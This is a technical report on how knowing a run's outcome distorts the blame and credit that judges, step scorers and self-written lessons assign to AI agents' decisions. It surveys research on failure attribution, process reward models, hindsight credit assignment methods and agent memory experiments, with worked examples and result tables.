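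It would also help to know whether wrong guesses tend to fall too late or too early, but the researchers counted how often a guess landed within a few steps of the right one in either direction. On the Magentic-One runs, the judge that read everything came within five steps 43% of the time. That is much higher than the 4 or 5% for the exact step, but a window of eleven steps is up to eleven times as easy to hit as a single step. Random guessing could score as much as 46%, so these results are weak evidence that the judge found even the right part of the run.

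Longer runs were harder for every method, and accuracy at naming the step fell almost to zero on runs of 93 to 130 steps. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results on Magentic-One. When judging one step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found the right step 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o, but o1 was worse at naming the agent from the whole run (41% against 54%). DeepSeek R1 did worse than GPT-4o on three of four measures. These models are now old, so the percentages are not estimates for judges in use at the end of 2026.

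A developer can still learn something from a judge that is usually wrong about individual runs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A judge's mistakes can cancel out in a count over many runs if they are scattered, but not if the judge consistently leans towards blaming one kind of step. If developers trained an agent on that judge's verdicts, the agent would learn to change the wrong action.

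### Scorers that put the blame on the last step

The evidence that outcomes distort which step gets blamed is stronger in mathematics. Developers often train a process reward model, or step scorer, a language model adapted to score each step of a solution instead of writing text. Training it requires many examples of steps labeled good or bad. Human labels are expensive, so developers frequently derive the labels from final results.

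Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team describe how this works in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They took about 500,000 problems with known answers and had models write six to eight solutions to each. From each step of every solution, they had a model finish the solution eight times. Under "hard" labels, a step was good if at least one of the eight attempts reached the correct answer and bad if none did. Under "soft" labels, a step's value was the share of attempts that succeeded.

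These labels measure whether a solution can still be rescued, which is different from whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error, but a model continuing from it notices and recovers 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

so the faulty step would usually get a good label. At the last step, by contrast, there is normally nothing left to rescue. The solution has stated its answer, and the label simply records whether that answer is right. Final results therefore give noisy labels to the middle of a solution and a nearly certain one to its end, and a scorer trained on them can learn that the end is the safest place to put a low score.

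The way developers choose between scorers adds to this. In a common test, best-of-N, a model writes several solutions to a problem, the scorer picks one, and the pick counts as a success if its final answer is correct. The score of a whole solution is often the product of its step scores, so one low step score makes the whole score low. If nine steps get 0.95 and the last gets 0.05, the product is about 0.03. A scorer can therefore do well by recognising a wrong answer when it appears, without finding the earlier mistake that led to it.

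Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four publicly available step scorers gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. In a ten-step solution, a lowest score placed at random would fall there 10% of the time. The researchers attribute this pattern to developers' focus on best-of-N, which they say has turned step scorers into something closer to judges of the final result. The two scorers that the team released showed the pattern much less. The team trained these on final-result labels too, but only where a model judge that read the steps agreed about the location of the error.

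A low score on the last step can be correct, since some solutions go wrong only at the end. But the same four scorers were also poor at finding the first mistake in solutions from ProcessBench, where human experts had marked it. On a 100-point measure that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, they each averaged between 31 and 42, compared with 73.5 for the smaller of the Qwen team's two scorers.

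The team also trained scorers from the same starting model on labels from different sources. A scorer trained on 860,000 examples labelled by final results got 40.1 on ProcessBench, while one trained on 264,000 examples labelled by people got 56.5. In best-of-eight tests, the scorer trained on final results did slightly better (65.9% against 64.9%). A developer who looked only at best-of-eight would have chosen the scorer that was worse at locating errors.

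Another result from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues supports the same reading. When they used only the last score, scorers trained on final results became better at picking solutions, while those trained on labels from people or from a model judge became worse. For the scorers trained on final results, the last score was evidently a rating of the whole solution.

Outcomes affect blame here, but through a different mechanism from hindsight bias in people. The scorer isn't told how a new solution turned out, but the labels it learned from already reflected outcomes. Hiding the result during scoring would therefore not remove what it learned.

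### Right answers with broken reasoning

A judge who gives too much weight to the result is also likely to miss mistakes in work that succeeded. Such mistakes are not rare. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical reasoning, automatically scores how well a model's reasoning follows the standard steps of a solution. Of 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) had process scores of 3 or below, which the researchers describe as possible "lucky guesses". When the Qwen team checked correct answers by hand, they found flawed reasoning more often on harder problems.

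ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. Comparing these with all the flawed solutions shows whether a right answer makes a mistake harder to find. The next table gives the percentage of solutions in which each of two scorers found the first wrong step. The Qwen team built both scorers from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset labelled by final results, and the other on PRM800K, which people labelled step by step.

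| Source of problems | Final-result labels: all flawed solutions | Final-result labels: right answer only | Human labels: all flawed solutions | Human labels: right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 18.9 | 9.6 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.4 | 4.3 | 35.7 | 31.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 4.0 | 1.2 | 29.8 | 28.2 |

The scorer trained on final results was at best about half as good at finding mistakes when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The scorer trained on human labels did about equally well in both cases. This difference suggests that training on results taught the first scorer to overlook mistakes that didn't make the answer wrong. If those mistakes were simply subtler, both scorers should have done worse on them.

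This evidence is limited because the two datasets differ in size and problems as well as labels, and the first scorer found so few errors on the harder problems that its last two rows are based on a handful of solutions. Even so, it is the most direct evidence here that outcomes affect which steps a model faults, because it compares failures with successes and includes a scorer that did not learn from results.

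General-purpose judges have done better on a related test. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defined "fallacy oversight" as ignoring errors in the reasoning and attending only to whether the final result is correct. One of its examples is an argument that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the reasoning is invalid, since it would also make 3.8 larger than 4.11.

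Their benchmark, CALM, has a judge choose the better of two answers to a question, then changes something about the answers and has the judge choose again. It tested fallacy oversight with 500 mathematics and science questions. Six language models of the time, acting as judges, scored between 0.917 and 0.985 for resistance to this bias, where 1 is perfect. But when asked which bias a judging prompt contained, GPT-4-Turbo identified fallacy oversight only 52% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 46%, although both identified most of the other biases far more often.

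*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated the test in October 2026 with two answers that both reached the correct result. The researchers put errors into the reasoning of the better answer, so a judge that noticed the errors should switch to the other answer.

| Judge | Switched to the sound answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95% |
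| Qwen3.8-27B | 93% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% |

Of the five judges from 2026, only Gemini 3.8 Flash met the researchers' threshold for a bias, which required clear evidence that it missed more than 5 flaws in 100 beyond chance. None of the five did better than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Some of the recorded misses may not be real, because the test also counts a miss when a judge preferred the sound answer from the start and so had no reason to switch. On the unaltered mathematics and science questions, GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the supposedly worse answer about 6% of the time, which could account for most of its failures to switch.

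These judges had an easier task than a judge of an agent's run. They could compare the broken reasoning with a sound version beside it, and they had to choose an answer but didn't have to locate the error. A step scorer reads a single solution and has to find the exact step that is wrong. Even the Qwen team's larger scorer found it in only 58% of solutions with right answers, averaged across ProcessBench's four problem sources.

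The test also never varies the outcome, since both answers are always correct. It shows that current judges usually detect flawed reasoning when the answer is correct, but not whether they would detect it more often if the answer were wrong. Researchers could test this by attaching the same flawed argument to a right answer in one version and a wrong answer in the other, then asking the judge which step was at fault.

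## How a result-aware judge changes the credit an agent learns from

A judge shown how a run ended can still give every action the right credit, but only if the judge estimates one probability accurately. Overestimating that probability can lead the judge to reward the worse of two tools.

### Exact credit from a known result

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, worked out how to assign credit by looking back from a result. Their formula uses an action's hindsight probability, *h*, to calculate its advantage, meaning how much better the action does than the agent's usual mix of choices:

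advantage of *a* = average of (1 − π/*h*) × *Z* over the runs in which the agent took *a*

Here π is the probability of the action before anyone knows the result, *h* is its probability given the result, and *Z* is the return, or total reward. By Bayes' rule, *h*/π equals the probability of that return given the action divided by its overall probability. If the action made no difference to the return, *h* equals π and the action gets no credit. If it made the return more likely, *h* is larger than π and the bracket is positive.

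Suppose the two-tool agent hasn't yet learned which tool is better and calls each half the time. Over 100 nights it calls A 50 times and succeeds 45 times, and calls B 50 times and succeeds 30 times. A accounts for 45 of the 75 successes, so its hindsight probability after a success is 0.6, and B's is 0.4. With *Z* = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the credit is

A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/0.6) = +0.15

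B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5/0.4) = −0.15

The agent succeeds 75% of the time overall. A's success rate of 90% is 15 points above that, and B's 60% is 15 points below.

The formula also handles luck in single runs better than one might expect. A successful call to B gets −0.25, even though the export worked, because a success makes it less likely that the agent called B. Failures get zero here only because their return is zero. If the developer scores a failure as −1 instead, the hindsight probability of A after a failure is 0.2, since A causes 5 of the 25 failures. A failed call to A then gets

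(1 − 0.5/0.2) × (−1) = +1.5

The agent gets credit for calling A even when the call fails, because calling A made failure less likely. Averaging over successes and failures gives A an advantage of +0.30 and B an advantage of −0.30. Both values are again exact, on a scale twice as wide. A judge would turn the credit for a failed call into blame only if it put A's hindsight probability after a failure above 0.5.

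Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that the formula introduces no systematic error when *h* is accurate. In practice they had to estimate *h*, so they trained a small predictor to guess the action from the return. They tested the method on small artificial tasks, some with a lot of chance. In one, two actions usually led to two different states, whose random rewards averaged 1 and 2 and overlapped heavily. The hindsight method learned faster than a standard method on this task. In another, random rewards arrived between the decision and its consequence. The version that looks back from the return did only about as well as the standard method there, because its predictor first had to learn the pattern of the noise.

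### A judge who overstates the hindsight probability

Now suppose a judge supplies *h*, and overstates by 0.2 the hindsight probability of whichever action it saw succeed. After a successful call to A it says 0.8 instead of 0.6, and after a successful call to B it says 0.6 instead of 0.4. These numbers are an illustration and not a measurement of any model. The credit becomes

A: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/0.8) ≈ +0.34

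B: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5/0.6) = +0.10

The worse tool now earns a reward. A developer could detect the error by asking the judge about both tools after the same kind of result. The agent must have called one or the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but the judge's add up to 1.4. They also imply impossible success rates. If the overall success rate is 75%, a hindsight probability of 0.8 for A would mean that A succeeds 120% of the time.

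A still has more credit than B, so an agent with only these two tools initially shifts towards A, but about a fifth more slowly than it should. The trouble comes later, as the agent calls A more often. The table shows how the credit then changes, assuming that the judge keeps adding 0.2 but never gives a probability above 1.

| Share of calls that go to A | Exact credit for A | Exact credit for B | Distorted credit for A | Distorted credit for B |
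|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.34 | +0.10 |
| 70% | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.26 | +0.17 |
| 76% | +0.07 | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| 90% | +0.03 | −0.27 | +0.09 | +0.38 |

An extra 0.2 inflates B's credit more as the agent calls B less often. When the agent calls A on about 76% of nights, the two credits are equal and learning stops. The agent then succeeds on about 83% of nights, instead of the 90% it would reach by always calling A.

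A different error that also comes from knowing the outcome would do much less harm. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a judge does the same to each tool's chance of success after seeing it succeed, but still knows the overall success rate. It would then put A's chance at about 95% instead of 90%, and B's at 75% instead of 60%. If the agent called both tools equally often, A would get +0.19 credit and B would get 0. The agent would learn about 40% more slowly, but A would get more credit than B however often the agent called it, so the agent would still learn to always call A.

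What the agent learns therefore depends on both the size of the judge's hindsight bias and how the error varies between common and rare actions. None of the tests of models' foreseeability judgments measured that variation. Even without a biased judge, the ratio π/*h* is hard to estimate well, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) treats this as a practical obstacle to using the method.

### Noise and systematic distortion

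A judge could ignore the decision and score every success 1 and every failure 0. This is pure outcome bias, and it penalizes the sound call to A every time A fails. But A, the better tool, still scores higher on average, at 0.9 to B's 0.6. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes the standard training method as correct on average but so noisy that the agent needs a great deal of experience.

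The size of the problem depends on how much the tools differ and on what else happens in the run. Suppose a developer wants the gap between the two average scores to be twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

| Situation | Calls needed to each tool |
|---|---|
| A works 90% of the time and B works 60% | about 15 |
| The same tools, but an unrelated later step ruins half of all runs | about 80 |
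| A works 90% of the time and B works 88% | about 2,000 |

A judge that considers both the decision and the result can also keep A ranked above B. If it rates each call on its merits and then adds the same bonus for every success, A gets the bonus on 90% of its calls and B on 60%, so the bonus raises A's average rating more than B's. The bonus would mislead the agent if the recorded result left out something important, for example if A exported the file more often but sometimes sent it to the wrong customer.

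Uneven blame is a different matter. Suppose a run is going badly and will succeed only 10% of the time if the agent does nothing. A rescue attempt would raise that to 30%. The judge gives +1 for a success, −1 for a failure after a rescue attempt, and only −0.3 for a failure after doing nothing, perhaps because a failed rescue is easier to notice. These numbers are also an illustration. The average scores are

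Rescue: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40

Doing nothing: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = −0.17

The agent would learn to do nothing, although attempting a rescue triples its chance of success. Training methods usually compare scores with their average, so doing nothing would even receive positive credit. More runs would only make the wrong ranking more certain. If the judge blamed both failures equally, the average score would be −0.40 for attempting the rescue and −0.80 for doing nothing, and the agent would learn to attempt the rescue. Doing nothing scores higher once the penalty for failing after it drops below about 0.56.

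A developer can reduce noise by collecting more runs, but detecting systematically uneven blame requires comparing the judge's average score for each action with how often that action leads to success.

### Copying the runs that succeeded

Some methods, such as Decision Transformer, train a model to learn which actions went with which total rewards in past runs, without assigning credit to the actions. A developer then asks for a high reward, and the model takes the action that usually went with it.

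Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed why this fails when results depend on chance. They built a gambling task with three actions and collected data by choosing among them at random. One action always pays 1. Another also pays 1 about half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. Among the runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies this mixture and earns an average of

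(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The model could have earned a reward of 1 every time by taking the safe action. More data doesn't help, because a larger set of successful runs contains the same share of lucky gambles. By selecting only those runs, the developer has removed every case in which the gamble lost, so the gamble always succeeds in the data the model learns from. Paster and colleagues proved that copying runs selected for reaching a goal reliably reaches that goal only when the selection leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

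In the two-tool example, an agent that copied its successful runs would call A 60% of the time and B 40%, which are the hindsight probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues used these probabilities only to calculate credit, not to choose the agent's actions. An agent that acted on them would succeed on only 78% of nights. It could do better by running again with the new probabilities and copying the new successes. Each round multiplies the odds of calling A by 1.5, so after five rounds it would call A about 88% of the time. An agent that learns from one fixed collection of runs can't do this.

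Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It then replaces each run's reward with its group's average. In the gambling task, a group could contain all the runs that took the same action, so a lucky gamble would get the low average reward for gambling.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer on tasks where the best possible average was 1. In the gambling task, ESPER earned 1.00 and Decision Transformer earned −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer scored 0.57. Using all 5 million steps of the 2048 data instead of 5% of them did not improve the method that copied by reward. However, ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, and Paster and colleagues expect it to fail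 where that is too difficult.

The same problem arises when a developer uses a judge to pick good runs and trains an agent to imitate them. If the judge approves of a run mainly because it succeeded, the selected runs will include both sound decisions and lucky ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

### Taking luck out of the credit

Mesnard and colleagues wanted to reduce noise without introducing a distortion. They describe a girl, Alice, who joins a football game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and wins them the game. Before the game, Alice had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning, so the standard method treats the win as much better than expected and rewards everything she did. Given Megan's ability, however, the win was almost certain, so Alice's own play should get almost no credit.

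Their method subtracts an expectation that takes later information into account:

credit = return − expected return, given the situation and Φ

Φ stands for what the run revealed about outside influences. It must contain no information about the action the method is scoring. Megan's ability qualifies because Alice didn't affect it. For the export agent, an outage that would have stopped both tools would qualify, and a failure that night would not lower A's credit. An error message from A would not qualify, because it reveals that the agent called A.

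If Φ does reveal the action, the method can leave the agent's contribution out of the credit it assigns. Mesnard and colleagues showed this with a task where the agent sees a number and should reply with the same number. The reward falls as the reply gets further from that number, and random noise is added. The feedback after each attempt reflects the number, the reply and the noise. When they loosened the requirement that Φ be independent of the reply, performance collapsed. In the extreme case, the expected return always matches the actual one, so every action gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing.

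With the requirement in force, the new method kept working as the noise increased, while the standard method got much worse. With very little noise, the new method did worse than the standard one. Its Φ was never perfectly independent of the reply, so it attributed some of the agent's own results to chance. A judge who attributes too much to luck can also slow learning.

A second task tested credit over a longer run. The agent could pick up a key in the first room, collect apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. In the noisy version, the environment randomly set each apple's value to either 1 or 10 for each run. The apples made the total reward vary so much that the value of the key was hard to detect. The standard method needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the new method learned much faster.

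Mesnard and colleagues also tested Harutyunyan and colleagues' older hindsight methods on this task. The older methods did worse than the new method in the noisy version. In the version where every apple was worth 1, the standard method solved the task perfectly and the older methods struggled. Mesnard and colleagues suggest this was because the older methods depend heavily on learned hindsight probabilities, which can do harm when inaccurate. This is the closest experimental evidence here for the danger in the two-tool calculation, although the errors came from imperfect learning and not from a biased judge.

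Researchers do not fully agree on how to separate luck from skill. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides the return into a part the agent caused and a part outside its control. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) ask how the result would have changed if the agent had acted differently in that run. They keep the observed events wherever the altered run matches the original. They then divide the total difference among the actions using Shapley values, a standard formula for dividing a joint result among contributors.

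Li and colleagues test this idea with a task called SkillLuck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, one final action always earns 1 and the other earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does. They report that none of the prominent earlier methods, including Harutyunyan and colleagues', assigns fully correct credit on this task.

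Part of this disagreement is about what credit should mean. An agent that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch, so neither first action is better by the ordinary definition of advantage. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit in a successful run on the skill branch, where the agent's choices determined the result. Their definition may help an agent find the branch where it can improve. Under the ordinary definition, the first action leading to that branch would get more credit only after the agent had started to learn the right last action.

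The last action on the luck branch is a simpler case, because it changes nothing and should get zero credit. Li and colleagues found that only their own method and the ordinary advantage gave it zero. An exact hindsight probability would also give zero, since *h* would equal π, so the hindsight method's error probably comes from the version they tested or from how they estimated the probability.

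Even a method of this kind can give negative credit to an unlucky call in a single run. When the two-tool agent picks each tool half the time, Li and colleagues' rules give a call to A +0.2 if it succeeds and −0.3 if it fails. The average over A's calls is still exactly right, at +0.15.

### Asking the agent's own model

Tan and colleagues' method of writing the successful ending into the prompt is called HCAPO. It has the agent's own model estimate *h*, because training a separate predictor is difficult when an action can be any piece of text. It proceeds as follows:

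1. The agent attempts the same task eight times from the same starting point.
2. With the ending in the prompt, the model scores how probable each action is. HCAPO averages over the action's words, so that long actions aren't at a disadvantage, and softens the differences between scores.
3. It divides each action's score by the average score in the same run and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
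4. It multiplies this ratio by the run's reward, which it discounts by 5% for each step that remained.
5. It compares the product with the average for the group and adds the difference to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole run. In successful runs, it replaces negative corrections with zero, a rule that Tan and colleagues call "do-no-harm".

The third step differs from the original formula, which compares the action's probability before and after the result is known. HCAPO never computes the earlier probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that an action may score highly in hindsight simply because it was already plausible.

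Suppose a run contains a routine step that the model would take 95% of the time whether or not it was given the ending, and a decisive step whose probability rises from 30% without the ending to 60% with it. The correct ratios are 1 for the routine step and 2 for the decisive one. If each action were a single word, HCAPO's ratios would be about 1.05 and 0.95, so the routine step would get more credit. RELACE avoids this by computing each action's probability with and without the ending. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, RELACE succeeded in 96.4% of household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator, compared with 87.0% for HCAPO. But RELACE also compares actions taken from the same state, so the better ratio may account for only part of the gain.

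HCAPO has a further limit when results depend on chance. The reward for a failed run is zero, so the product in the fourth step is zero for every action, whatever scores the model gives. A sound decision therefore gets no protection when the run fails. This matters most early in training, when most runs fail. *TRCA* reports that 96.5% of a small model's early runs failed, although 72.2% of the actions in failed runs showed something useful, such as valid execution or progress on the task.

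The "do-no-harm" rule creates the opposite problem in successful runs. When the agent chooses A and B equally often, the correct ratio for a successful call to B is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which should lower its credit. If this produces a negative correction, the rule removes it, and the lucky call keeps the full credit of the successful run. The signal for the whole run still favours A on average, and the limits of 0.8 and 1.2 keep an inaccurate ratio from changing the product by more than a fifth. A badly biased judge therefore affects HCAPO less than the original formula, but HCAPO also corrects less for luck.

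Tan and colleagues noticed that in household tasks, the model readily scored the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes scored earlier steps too low, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. They addressed this by averaging each step's value with the next step's, which gives earlier steps some of the credit for later ones. With this change, the larger of their two models succeeded in 96.9% of household tasks instead of 91.4%.

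### Counting successes instead

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, obtain hindsight credit without asking a model anything. They assume that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. Bayes' rule then reduces the hindsight ratio to

*h*/π = chance of success from the next state / chance of success from the current state

If the agent finishes the task 20% of the time from the kitchen doorway and 60% of the time once it holds the mug, the action that takes it from the doorway to holding the mug has a ratio of 60% to 20%, or 3.

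GraphHCA estimates these chances by pooling the eight runs into a map that merges identical states. It records how often the agent took each action and works backwards from a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a 5% discount per step. Each action's raw credit is the logarithm of the ratio. The method compares this with the credit of other actions from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. Because it only counts, it takes about 0.14 seconds per training step, while HCAPO's extra pass through the model takes about 10 seconds.

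The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both teams trained the same two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each method appears beside the GRPO result from the same paper.

| Model and task | GRPO (Tan and colleagues) | HCAPO | GRPO (Zhu and colleagues) | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 95.7 |
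| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 56.8 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 91.4 | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66.1 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 82.4 |

Both methods beat GRPO in every row. But the two GRPO figures for the larger model on WebShop differ by 9.3 points, more than HCAPO's gain of 7.7. The gains on ALFWorld are large enough that this discrepancy between baselines matters less.

Neither team tested its method on a task designed so that a sound action could fail by chance. HCAPO's third benchmark was answering questions with a search engine, and GraphHCA's was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The results show that hindsight credit helps agents learn when actions have dependable consequences, but not whether it would keep a sound call to tool A from losing credit after a chance failure.

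One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing how a result-aware judge affects learning. GraphHCA normally values a state by the average of what followed it. When Zhu and colleagues instead valued each state by the best continuation observed, the agent's success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. Although ALFWorld is a predictable environment, luck can still affect what follows a state because, as Mesnard and colleagues note, the agent's own later choices are a kind of chance relative to an early action.

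When the environment is unpredictable, GraphHCA's formula no longer gives the hindsight ratio. In the two-tool example, a successful call to either tool ends in the same state, so the formula gives both calls a ratio of 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, although the correct ratios are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A failed call to A gets the same heavy penalty as a failed call to B. The step credit then depends only on whether the call succeeded, and it still favours A on average.

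The logarithm can also give the worse of two actions more credit. Suppose a cautious action always leads to a state from which the agent succeeds 30% of the time, while a bold action finishes the task half the time and otherwise makes success impossible, so the bold action is better. GraphHCA treats a zero chance of success as 1% to keep the logarithm finite, and the logarithm of 1% is about −4.6. Leaving out the discount, the average logarithm is −1.2 after the cautious action and −2.3 after the bold one. If the agent has chosen the two actions equally often, its combined credit over many runs is about +0.12 for the cautious action and −0.12 for the bold one, even with the GRPO advantage included. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their formula holds in such environments, but many tools that agents call fail at random. Repeating the ALFWorld experiments with random tool failures would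 show how much this matters in practice.

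## How chance results enter the lessons agents write for themselves

Some agents learn by reading plain-text lessons that a language model wrote after earlier runs, while their weights (the internal numbers that training changes) stay fixed. Such a lesson can be based on a single chance failure, whereas a training update combines the results of many runs.

### One instruction for successes and another for failures

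Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory of this kind, called ReasoningBank, for agents that browse the web and repair software. When a run ends, a model judge labels it a success or a failure. The same model then writes up to three lessons. Depending on the label, it is told to work out either why the run succeeded or why it failed and how to prevent the failure in future. ReasoningBank keeps all the lessons. Before a new task, it finds the most similar past task and adds the lessons from it to the agent's prompt.

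Lessons from failures can be useful. On 187 online shopping tasks, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The gain from adding failures was about six tasks.

Yan and Lee (2026), in *ReasoningBank*, a Google blog post named after the paper, say the judge's labels don't need to be perfectly accurate. Ouyang and colleagues had tested this by flipping some labels on purpose, and the agent did about equally well whether 70% or 90% were right. But a chance failure is a different problem. The run did fail, so the label is correct, but the model may look for a fault in a sound decision.

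### The same choice with opposite results

Nakayashiki tested for this in October 2026 using the 256 two-tool tasks described earlier, in which a log shows that one tool is clearly more reliable. For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four short runs, in which the agent called the better tool and succeeded, called the better tool and failed, called the worse tool and succeeded, or called the worse tool and failed. Every failure was a temporary error, such as a brief server outage, and so was not evidence of the tool's long-run reliability.

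The experiment had three steps:

1. A model read one of the runs and wrote lessons from it, following ReasoningBank's success or failure instruction with two small changes. One of the changes allowed it to name the tools.
2. A new session of the same model, the reader, received the task, the full log, the result of the previous run and one note.
3. The reader named the tool it would call first in the next run.

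The note was either the lesson from the previous run, a lesson from a run in which the same choice had the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool first. All readers knew how the previous run had ended. If the failure alone had made them switch tools, those who got the irrelevant fact would have switched too.

Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before running the experiment. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, as a percentage averaged over the models.

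| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant fact | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Better tool failed | **11.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 12.0 |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.2 |

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% of readers with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki's main measure also subtracts the small difference between these two groups after a success:

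(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6 points. The lesson had this effect only when combined with a reported failure. When readers saw the same lesson after the better tool succeeded, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

This behavior might lower an agent's success rate only slightly. Suppose the export agent reads only the lesson from the previous night. At the average rates in the table, it would call tool B on about one night in 80, and its overall success rate would fall from 90% to about 89.6%. The drop is small because tool A seldom fails and because readers nearly always went back to the better tool after calling the worse one, whether or not that call had succeeded.

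When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect (0.2 points on the same measure, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5). The largest effect was in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

### Large differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for the main measure, so their effect was zero. The effect was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and 27.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six of the eleven models met Nakayashiki's standard for carrying chance results forward. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, did not.

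Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment cannot show whether Opus 5.5 writes better lessons than Qwen 3.8 Max or is better at disregarding bad ones. A developer also can't predict how often a model's own lessons will lead it to the worse tool by checking whether it obeys a bare order to use that tool. Kimi K3 never followed such an order and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but after a chance failure their own lessons led them to the worse tool in 12.5% and 10.5% of runs, respectively.

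### When switching tools is a clear error

The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where the log contained only the counts of successes and failures.

Only the 4.2 points are clearly an error, because the better tool remains the right choice if failures are independent. Without a statement that they are, a reader might reasonably suspect that the tool has broken. Suppose a broken tool always fails, and the two tools otherwise succeed 90% and 60% of the time. Switching after one failure would then make sense if the agent already thought there was about a 5% or greater chance that the better tool had broken.

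This suspicion may not justify the 18.1 points. Readers were told in the prompt that both tools were working that day, and those given the irrelevant fact almost never switched after the same failure. The lesson contained no observation that readers lacked. However, readers knew only that their notes came from earlier runs of the task, so they could have assumed that the lesson was based on more than that one failure.

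The two halves also consisted of different tasks, so Nakayashiki treats the gap between them as descriptive, not as a measure of the effect of the statement about independence. A direct test would run the same tasks with and without the statement.

### A lesson that misled its reader, and one that did not

In one task, an agent had two tools for running a backup. The better tool had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs and the worse one in 196, and failures were independent, according to the log. After the better tool failed by chance, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a lesson titled "Fall back to the other backup tool when the first backup tool fails". The lesson was to try the other tool immediately, in the same run.

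This is sensible advice for an agent in the middle of a run, but the reader was starting a new one. It chose the worse tool, explaining that the better one had just failed and that the stored guidance was to fall back to the alternative, though it also noted that failures were independent. When given the irrelevant fact instead, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the better tool and explained that the previous failure did not affect the new run.

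This lesson does not criticise the original choice of tool, so chance can affect an agent's later actions even if the model that wrote the lesson did not misjudge the decision. The agent that read the lesson made the main mistake by applying a recovery step outside the situation it was meant for. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that free-form lessons often help on similar tasks but do harm when agents apply them in the wrong context, and that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones.

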